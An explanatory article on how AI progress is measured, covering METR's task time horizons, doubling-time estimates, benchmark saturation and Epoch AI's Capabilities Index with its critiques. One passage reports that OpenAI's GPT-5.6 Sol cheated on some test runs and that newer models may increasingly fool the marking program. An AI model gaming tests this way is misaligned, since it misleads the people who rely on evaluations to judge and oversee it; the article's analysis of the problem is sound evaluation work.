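*Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. The two horizons are 3.42 doublings apart, so b is 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41. With these values, the curve predicts a success rate of 71% on one-hour tasks and 33% on 16-hour tasks.

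These are averages over tasks that vary a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the same tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

### From horizons to a doubling time

To measure progress, METR plots the horizons of successive models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. For two models, the calculation resembles the one for halving times in face recognition:

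doubling time = elapsed time / log₂(new horizon / old horizon).

In January 2026, METR introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later. The horizon grew by a factor of 5.33, or 2.41 doublings, so the doubling time was 113 days.

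A line fitted to many models depends less on any two of them, but it still depends on where the data start. The next table shows METR's three estimates from January. The last column gives the horizon each estimate predicts, starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, for a frontier model released on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra.

| Data since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Predicted horizon, September 2026 |
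|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 15 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 24 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 48 hours |

If the pace had been constant since 2019, the three estimates should differ only by chance. They get shorter as the early years drop out, which suggests that progress accelerated. But the models released since 2024 contribute to all three estimates, so the estimates are not independent evidence.

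A formal test for acceleration checks whether a line with a bend fits the data better than a straight one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, the machine-learning test WeirdML V2, but the data for that test covered only about a year before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such a short baseline makes a change of pace hard to detect.

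### New tasks, a corrected error and cheating

METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 with the new tasks, although the models were the same. METR re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models. The others were no longer available, would have needed considerable changes to the harness, or had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

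The change of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 to 214 minutes, but Opus 4.5's only from 289 to 320. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 three and a half months after GPT-5, so the growth between the two models corresponds to a doubling time of 101 days on the old tasks and 188 days on the new ones. The new tasks made the trend since 2024 look faster overall, but its most recent stretch look slower.

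In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The mistake concerned regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from becoming too steep. If a model solves most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so too strong a penalty overstates the horizon. If the correction had cut Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes unchanged, the doubling time between them would have risen from 113 days to 130.

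How METR treated cheating mattered far more for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated. The horizon is longer if those runs count as successes than if they count as failures. The highest estimate is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which is 13 months of progress at 89 days per doubling.

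Scoring cheating runs by the same rule for every model doesn't fully solve this problem, because newer models may cheat more often than older ones. Counting every cheating run as a failure gives too short a horizon to a model that cheats on tasks it could have done honestly, while counting every one as a success means the horizon partly measures skill at fooling the marking program. METR could close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks on both old and new models.

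### Too few long tasks

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Those few long tasks were enough while models failed at most tasks that take people a few hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated. In May, METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 hours to 55, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

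A simplified example shows how much can depend on one task. Suppose the curve has the steepness calculated above for Opus 4.5, and the only evidence about a model is its result on five 16-hour tasks. The model's estimated horizon is 8 hours if it solves two of them, 32 hours if it solves three, and about 170 hours if it solves four. METR's real estimates are steadier because they use every task and several runs of each, but results on short tasks provide little evidence of where success falls to 50% on long ones.

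A rate of improvement is much more uncertain than a single horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, came out two and a half months earlier and had a horizon of about five hours. The central estimates imply a doubling time of two months, but the bottom of the interval implies two and a half years and the top implies three weeks. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

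On a percentage test like MMLU, a ceiling makes progress seem to slow down. With time horizons, a ceiling can make progress seem either slower or faster. If METR recorded every very capable model at 16 hours, the trend would flatten. If it extrapolated beyond its longest tasks, a few lucky successes could look like a breakthrough. Reporting "at least 16 hours" avoids both errors but gives no definite point to plot on the trend line.

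The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus suggested a partial solution in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He pointed out that the existing tasks still leave plenty of room to measure progress if we require a success rate of 80%, and he objected that 50% is a low bar anyway. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours, well within the range where METR has more tasks. METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so the 80% horizon is better for measuring the recent pace. The two horizons can still differ for a single model. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models.

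Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises METR for basing its human times on a small, biased sample of people. If its testers were slow by the same factor on every task, all horizons would be too long but the doubling time would still be right. The doubling time would be wrong if that factor grew with the length of the task. Suppose the true time is proportional to the measured time raised to the power 0.8, so that a task measured as ten times longer than another really takes only 6.3 times as long. Each measured doubling is then worth 0.8 of a true one, and a doubling time of 89 days becomes 111. Cotra notes that METR more often has to guess the human times for its long tasks, where such an error would matter most.

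### Longer tasks in November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next set of results on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds tasks that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

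A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is a little shorter than the four months that news reports usually give for METR's earlier trend, but longer than the 89 days in METR's January table. Neither comparison shows that the pace has changed, because the tasks have changed too. METR could separate the two effects by comparing the doubling times of the same models on both sets of tasks.

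The new result helps decide between the January estimates. If a work week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was well above the 15 hours predicted from data since 2019, and closer to the 48 hours predicted from data since 2024 than to the 24 hours predicted from data since 2023. From Opus 4.5 to Astra, the horizon would have doubled about every 97 days. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. All of this assumes that an hour on the new tasks is as difficult as an hour on the old ones, which is the main weakness of the comparison.

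METR also tried tasks that require judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show how well models do now, but not yet how fast they are improving. Scores on the evaluation task could also hide early progress, because a model's designs could go from hopeless to nearly useful and still score zero.

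METR also uses a measure called the expenditure horizon, which doesn't require ever longer tasks. It is the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for every 1% gain in speed. It gave six models the same advanced starting point and up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

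There is no pass mark, so better models can keep scoring higher until the training can hardly get any faster. Each record makes the next improvement harder, so later models would have to start from the same version. The cost of human work is also very uncertain, because METR based it on interviews with two contributors and on an AI model's estimates.

To assess Anthropic's pace that month, METR used an index of benchmark scores and found the scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

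### Could the same data fit a curve that levels off?

Some critics argue that METR's horizons fit a slowing curve as well as an exponential one. The usual candidate is again a logistic curve, this time of the horizon against the date. It begins almost exactly like an exponential and later flattens out at a maximum. At any point on it,

current doubling time = early doubling time / (1 − horizon / maximum).

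Suppose the early doubling time is 100 days and the horizon is now 40 hours. If the maximum is 400 hours, the doubling time has risen only to 111 days, a change far too small to detect in METR's data. If the maximum is 80 hours, it has already risen to 200 days.

METR replies that it has seen no sign of a slowdown, so a logistic curve is a poor fit. It adds that with data from only the early part of the curve, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the maximum. The second point is correct, but it weakens the first, because a logistic curve with a high enough maximum fits the data about as well as an exponential. The absence of a slowdown therefore rules out only a maximum close to the current horizon.

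For models up to March 2025, the original study found that an exponential curve fitted the trend much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply and reaches infinity on a definite date. This is good evidence about the trend's past shape, but it can't establish how long the trend will last. Critics who predict a slowdown need evidence from outside the chart, such as limits on computing power or training data.

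### Cyber tasks and the wider labour market

The UK government's AI Security Institute estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. Its estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7, which raises the implied growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year. The revision could also reflect different tasks or a different choice of period, so it doesn't by itself prove that the pace doubled. But it comes from a second organisation and points in the same direction as METR's results since 2024.

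METR has also studied other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends, although the horizons differed widely and much of the data was less reliable. It also found that models do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

A study of labour-market tasks measures success rates rather than time horizons, and finds that the share of failures halves every 2.19 to 2.76 years. We can convert METR's trends to the same measure by using the Opus 4.5 curve again. Cutting failures from 50% to 25% at a fixed task length adds 1.10 to the log-odds of success, which takes 2.7 doublings of the horizon on that curve. That is about eight months at 89 days per doubling, or about a year and a half at 196 days. Progress on the labour-market tasks was therefore slower than even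 METR's slowest trend would imply.

The difference probably comes partly from the tasks, since programs can check METR's tasks automatically and developers can train models on similar work. The choice of scale also matters. Length measures difficulty well only if models fail much more often on long tasks than on short ones. If the curve is nearly flat, with a b of 0.1, raising the success rate from 50% to 60% multiplies the horizon by more than 16. A modest improvement or a small error in the success rate would then change the horizon enormously. When length predicts success this weakly, success rates give a more sensible picture of progress. For METR's software tasks, where length predicts success fairly well, horizons have an advantage because researchers can extend the scale by adding longer tasks.

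### OpenAI's real research tasks

The technology writer Ramez Naam compares benchmark horizons with data from inside AI companies. He finds that the 80% horizon, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, is about 9 minutes of human work for real research tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than such estimates imply.

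Some difference in level is to be expected, because METR's testers are new to a task, while a company's researchers know their own projects and may be up to ten times as fast. Real tasks are also messier than METR's. If these differences stayed constant, they would not affect the doubling time, so Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more for measuring progress.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for two ranges of task length, from which we can roughly calculate both horizons. If we treat the ranges as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, which are one doubling apart, the difference between their log-odds of success is the steepness b.

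| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Steepness b | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trends. The implied 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. So the same data support Naam's claim much more strongly at 80% than at 50%. The 80% figures are less certain, because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the table.

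The two horizons diverge because the curve became flatter, so success depended less on task length. One possible reason is that a growing share of the remaining failures comes from problems that also affect short tasks, such as unclear instructions or broken tools. Better models would then keep raising the 50% horizon while the 80% horizon barely moved. The slower-growing 80% horizon is the relevant one for a company that wants to leave routine work to an agent without checking it.

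OpenAI's mix of tasks can also change, and the overall success rate depends on that mix, just as CASP's average score depends on its mix of targets. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. As researchers trust their agents more, they will probably give them harder work, so OpenAI's success rates may understate how much the agents improved.

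## The Epoch Capabilities Index: joining many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI collects models' scores on about 40 benchmarks and uses them to estimate a single number for each model. It relies mostly on existing results and doesn't need human completion times, whereas METR has to find out how long each new task takes skilled people before using it to measure AI models. Epoch AI notes that models get close to the maximum score on most benchmarks within one to three years. An index that joins easy old benchmarks to hard new ones can track progress for longer than a single benchmark can.

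*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Three of the five researchers worked at Epoch and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the study.

### From capability to score

The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. It assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D))).

This is a logistic curve, like the one METR fits to task lengths. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. It is steep when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

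With an illustrative slope of 0.1 per point, the formula gives these scores:

| Capability minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 30 | 95% |
| 40 | 98% |

A model that goes from 0 to 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty raises its score on that benchmark by 23 percentage points, while one that goes from 30 to 40 points above raises its score by only 3. Both improvements are 10 points on the index because both add 1 to the log-odds of the score.

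A model with a given capability gets different scores on different benchmarks. A version of GPT-5 mini with an index score of 142 got 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, which contains competition mathematics problems, and 19% on FrontierMath, which is much harder. If both benchmarks had a slope of 0.1, their difficulties would be about 129 and 156.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope at once. They found the values that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, which takes a computer a few seconds.

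### Shared models and two fixed values

The researchers had only about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a full grid of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They could still compare models that had no benchmark in common, because other models had scores on several benchmarks and so linked those benchmarks together. To keep enough overlap, they left out every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

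Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73% on the old one and 27% on the new one. On the shared scale, the model is 10 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 10 below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 20 points harder. A later model takes only the new benchmark and scores 73%. That puts it 20 points above the first model and 30 above the old benchmark's difficulty, so it should score about 95% on the old benchmark. One model that took both benchmarks is enough to link them here only because we already know the slopes. Estimating a slope requires scores from models of different capability on the same benchmark.

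Benchmark scores, however many there are, can't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. As with Arena's ratings, adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change them either. The researchers therefore have to fix two values, much as the freezing and boiling points of water once fixed the Celsius scale.

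To set the scale in their paper, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. These two models were 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, so one of those units equals about 24 index points.

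The choice of fixed values doesn't affect whether progress has sped up, because the ratio between two rates is the same in any unit. But a rate of 14 points a year means only that the frontier advances each year by 70% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. To make the numbers more concrete, Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's time horizons. The two measures agreed well, and by the researchers' formula, the time horizon doubles with about every 4.5 index points.

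The index does less to keep testing conditions constant. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself in a consistent way but takes most results from other organisations, which may have used different harnesses for different models. When a model has several results on one benchmark, the Rosetta Stone data uses the highest. As with private variants on Arena, using the highest result makes recent progress look faster if testers try more settings with new models than they did with old ones.

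### Finding an acceleration in simulated data

Ho and colleagues also tested how soon the method would detect a sudden acceleration. They couldn't do this with real data, because nobody knows the true capabilities of real AI systems, so they simulated histories in which they knew them.

In a typical simulation, 600 models appear between 2020 and 2030. Capability rises in a straight line, with some noise for each model, at roughly the real pace until the start of 2027, when the pace doubles. The difficulty of 30 benchmarks rises steadily throughout. Each model gets scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discard scores near 0% or 100%. They estimate the capabilities from the scores alone and look for a bend in the frontier. They count an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend exceeds the slope before it by a large enough factor.

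With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half to four times the moderate level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The method found a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a doubling.

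The researchers also ran simulations without any acceleration, and the method still reported acceleration in 38% of them on average. The false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period. Epoch AI writes in its summary of the paper for a general audience that the method can "reliably" detect a doubling within two to three months, but it doesn't mention the false alarms.

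A false alarm rate of 38% makes a single alarm weak evidence. Suppose the pace doubles in 10 of 100 periods, and the method detects all ten. It would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90 periods, so fewer than one alarm in four would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

Real data are also likely to be harder to interpret than the simulated data, because real models can be strong in one field and weak in another. Each simulated model had a single capability, as the index assumes.

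### The bend in April 2024

To look for an acceleration in the real data, Epoch fits a line in two pieces:

frontier score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T).

Here t is the date and T is the date of the bend. Before T the last term is zero, so the frontier rises by b points a year. After T it rises by b + c points a year. The two pieces meet at T, so the line can change slope there but can't jump.

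Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies this to 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It fits the line only to the 17 models that set a new record. Epoch tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards. Epoch describes this as a 90% acceleration, although the ratio of the two slopes is 1.85, an increase of 85%.

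A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has two more adjustable numbers. Epoch therefore compared the lines using AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise extra adjustable numbers, and the bent line scored better on both. When Epoch repeated this on 2,000 random resamples of the frontier points, the bent line scored better in 90% of them on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

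The size and date of the acceleration are much less certain than its existence. The 90% confidence interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Ho and colleagues had found a bend in the same month, with a ratio of 1.95. This was just below their threshold of 2, so their method would not have flagged it. When they included the sparser data from before 2023, the ratio was about 1.7. These estimates share most of their data, so they don't independently confirm one another.

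The table lists a few of the record-setting models to show where the bend comes from. The last column gives the rate since the model in the row above.

| Model | Release | Index score | 90% interval | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104–122 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 115–133 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 117–130 | 1.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 140–144 | 22 |
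| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 152–158 | 14 |

The frontier hardly moved in the year after GPT-4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index far longer than any other model. The frontier then rose by 15 points in just over eight months, and has since risen at a pace between these two. The early scores are imprecise, so the flat year may partly reflect measurement error. If GPT-4's true score was 120, which is well within its interval, the frontier rose by about 7 points that year and the later acceleration was less sharp.

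### A jump and a faster trend

The rise from GPT-4 Turbo to o1 looks more like a jump than a bend, but a line made of two connected pieces can't represent a jump. In April 2026, Epoch AI therefore compared eight kinds of curve on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. The curves included a straight line, a line with a bend, several smooth curves that keep getting steeper, and separate lines for models with and without reasoning.

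To compare the curves, Epoch fitted each one to only the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the following six months. It then added the next data point and repeated the process. Fitting the noise in past data doesn't help a flexible curve in this test, because that noise doesn't predict new scores. Epoch also tried several ways of choosing the data. In one, it interpolated a value for every day so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

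On the first three measures, which had accelerated, separate lines fitted the data best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best.

A jump would also explain why the bend falls in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. If the frontier jumps in September and then rises faster, extending the later line backwards makes it cross the earlier one before September. With slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year, a jump of about 3 points would put the crossing in April.

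Over longer periods, the faster pace matters more than the jump. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. With a jump of 3 points, the frontier would be 11 points above the old trend after one year and 19 above it after two. The faster pace would account for 8 and 16 of those points, respectively.

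It is less clear whether progress is still accelerating. On each measure, some of the smooth curves predicted nearly as well as the separate lines, and those curves imply that progress keeps speeding up. But Epoch's later analysis describes the frontier's rise since September 2024 as linear, which suggests that the pace changed only once.

Reasoning may not be the only cause of the acceleration. Over the same few months, developers began to use more computing power when models answer, and to train models more heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. This training works best where a program can check the answers, as in the mathematics and programming tasks that dominate those three measures. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. So the acceleration may be smaller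 for work that is harder to check.

### Would another scale remove the bend?

The finding that the frontier's pace nearly doubled depends on the assumption that ten index points are the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. This assumption comes from the logistic curve, not from the benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues chose that curve because it is simple and because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shape over time.

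They also tried a formula in which the score rises in a straight line with capability until it reaches 100%. Under this formula, a rise from 50% to 73% on a single benchmark represents nearly eight times as large a gain in capability as a rise from 95% to 98%, whereas under the logistic formula the two gains are about the same. Yet the formulas fit the data about equally well, with the logistic explaining 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight-line formula 86.8%.

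In practice the two scales would probably differ less than in this example, because most models have some scores in the middle range, where the formulas nearly agree. But many other scales are possible. If we divided every interval above GPT-4 Turbo's score by 1.85, the bend would disappear and no model would change rank. Braun raised the same problem about NAEP.

People's impressions of the models are little help in choosing between scales. On the paper's scale, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.0, but many users found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that people noticed the later progress less because it came in many small releases. They add that the early scores rest on little data. The scale may also exaggerate recent gains, and the index provides no way to rule this out.

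Defenders of the ECI point to its agreement with other measures. Epoch found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. A commenter on Epoch AI's announcement of the index argued that, if AI progress is linear, the ECI is more likely to show a straight line than the logarithm of the time horizon is, because the ECI uses more data of more kinds. This broader data is a good reason to trust the ECI as a summary of benchmark results. It isn't evidence that equal intervals on the index are equal amounts of capability, because adding benchmarks to the same formula doesn't test that assumption.

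Comparing how long two developers took to get from GPT-4's level to o1's avoids the problem, because those times don't depend on how many index points separate the two levels.

### Benchmarks that follow the models

Researchers design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the tests change along with the models. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024, at about the same time as models trained for such work. Critics suspect that this change in the tests produced some of the acceleration.

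Errors in the estimated slopes could make steady progress look like acceleration. Critics have calculated that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about one and a half times as steep as older ones. The fitting procedure penalizes extreme values, which could make it underestimate the steepest slopes. Suppose a new benchmark's true slope is 0.15 and the fit puts it at 0.10. A rise in score from 50% to 82% would then count as 15 points on the index when it should count as 10. If this happened with most new benchmarks, a steady pace of improvement would appear to increase by half.

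METR's results may not be an independent check on this, because METR also joined a set of very short tasks to sets of longer ones. Progress on both measures could appear to speed up as frontier models move from one kind of test to the other. The steady pace on WeirdML V2, which is a single test, fits both the critics' explanation and Epoch's.

To test how much the choice of benchmarks mattered, Ho and colleagues dropped random selections of benchmarks and recalculated the average pace 100 times. The median was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 they had found with all the data. This shows that the result doesn't depend on any single benchmark, but a bias shared by most of the newer benchmarks would remain in nearly every selection.

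For the second check, they divided recent benchmarks into those with a published result from a leading developer and those without one. If developers tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise, models should look better on the first group. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on that group, or about two and a half months of progress, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. So there is no strong evidence that developers inflate the index this way. The check doesn't test whether benchmark writers favour the skills that new models happen to have.

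Epoch planned to let users calculate the index from benchmarks they choose. Critics could then leave out the reasoning benchmarks and see whether the bend remains.

New benchmarks are also a problem while most models score close to zero on them. Such scores give little evidence of how difficult the benchmark is, and Ho and colleagues think the fit tends to overestimate its difficulty. Scores near the ceiling are also uninformative. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simple model of FrontierMath's hardest tier, in which a score of 50% puts a model at 161.6 ± 0.75 on the index, while a score of 95% puts it at 176 ± 4. The frontier's most recent points are therefore precise only if there are benchmarks of suitable difficulty for the newest models.

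### Several abilities in one number

The index assumes that a model better at one thing is better at everything, which is clearly false in detail. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Anthropic had apparently put more effort into programming and Google more into images.

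Models that do well on one benchmark generally do well on others, though. Among 15 benchmarks with enough shared models, Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks from different fields and 0.68 between benchmarks in the same field. If mathematics, programming and reasoning were largely separate abilities, the correlation should be higher within fields.

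The high correlations between benchmarks are good evidence that one number is a reasonable summary, but they are calculated across models of very different ability. Nearly any 2025 model beats nearly any 2023 model at everything, which produces a high correlation even if the best 2025 models have quite different strengths.

The choice of abilities also affects a rate of improvement more than it affects a broad ranking. Suppose a developer's new model gains 20 points in programming and 10 in everything else. An index that gives programming half the weight shows a gain of 15, and one that gives it 80% shows a gain of 18. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves also roughly doubles its weight, even though the models have answered the same questions.

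An alternative to a single index is to estimate several numbers per model. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses separate scales for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out tasks over many steps) and older question-and-answer tests. It also places groups of people on these scales. Models have passed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, while human experts still lead in fluid intelligence, a difference that a single index hides. But with four scales, each number depends on fewer results. Four of the analysis's ten runs also converged on a second solution, which moves the human groups and shifts some forecast dates by months or years.

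### Too few models for the statistics?

The ECI borrows its formula from item response theory, which school testers usually apply to thousands of pupils, whereas AI researchers have far fewer models to test. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They simulated results under 18,000 conditions, based on six widely used language model benchmarks, and compared four estimation methods. The traditional methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster methods could produce unreliable rankings when there were few models, or when the models' capabilities were not normally distributed, for example because they formed clusters.

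Jiang and colleagues studied results on individual questions, whereas the ECI treats each benchmark's average score as a single result. Epoch works with about 40 benchmarks instead of many thousands of questions, so the amount of computation is not a problem. But it has few models, and they are not a random sample, because developers release several similar versions at a time. Conditions that make rankings unreliable make rates of improvement even less reliable, because rates depend on the distances between models as well as their order.

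Defenders of item response theory reply that simple averages, the usual alternative, are worse. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, finds that averages give misleading rankings when many results are missing and the tests differ a lot in difficulty, as is the case in Epoch's data. If a weak model takes only an easy benchmark and scores 73%, and a stronger one takes only a hard benchmark and scores 50%, the average puts the weak model first. If the hard benchmark is 20 points harder and both slopes are 0.1, the index puts the stronger model 10 points ahead. Kang's argument justifies adjusting for difficulty, but it doesn't show that equal gaps on the index represent equal differences in capability.

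The adjustment also changes what the score means. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, points out that two models with the same share of correct answers can receive different ability estimates if they fail on different questions. Researchers could check whether such differences make sense if they had results for individual questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing these results, partly because they can reveal faulty questions and benchmarks that measure something other than the intended skill. Ho and colleagues would like to use them, but only average scores are available for many benchmarks.

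### Why old scores change

An index score can change years after the model's release, because Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. In July 2026, for example, Epoch added seven benchmarks. If new results show that an old benchmark was easier than it seemed, every model tested on it may lose some points, and other models' scores can shift slightly too.

So far the changes to well-tested models have been small:

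| Model | Earlier edition | Later edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.43 | 136.64 | +0.21 |
| o1 | 142.28 | 142.67 | +0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.03 | 144.63 | +0.60 |
| o3 | 146.76 | 147.06 | +0.30 |

Even changes of this size affect a rate measured over a short period. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1. The gain between them was 4.5 points in the earlier edition and 4.4 in the later one, both between 13 and 14 points a year. Taking o1's score from the earlier edition and o3's from the later one gives a gain of 4.8 points, or 14.5 a year. Epoch also changed its date for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 9 April 2025 in the earlier edition to 31 March in the later one.

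Revising old scores is still better than leaving them on an outdated scale, as happened with earlier versions of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch places old and new models together on the current scale, so comparisons within one edition use the same benchmark difficulties for every model. When Epoch added older models for its analysis of the acceleration, the ranking barely changed. The largest move was Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 97th place to 102nd.

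Epoch fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 20 points apart, even if new results change the evidence about them. The models were released 413 days apart, so the rate between them is always 17.7 points a year. If new data suggested that GPT-5's lead was smaller, the index would show larger gaps everywhere else instead. All the rates outside that period would then rise together, even if the other models' results hadn't changed.

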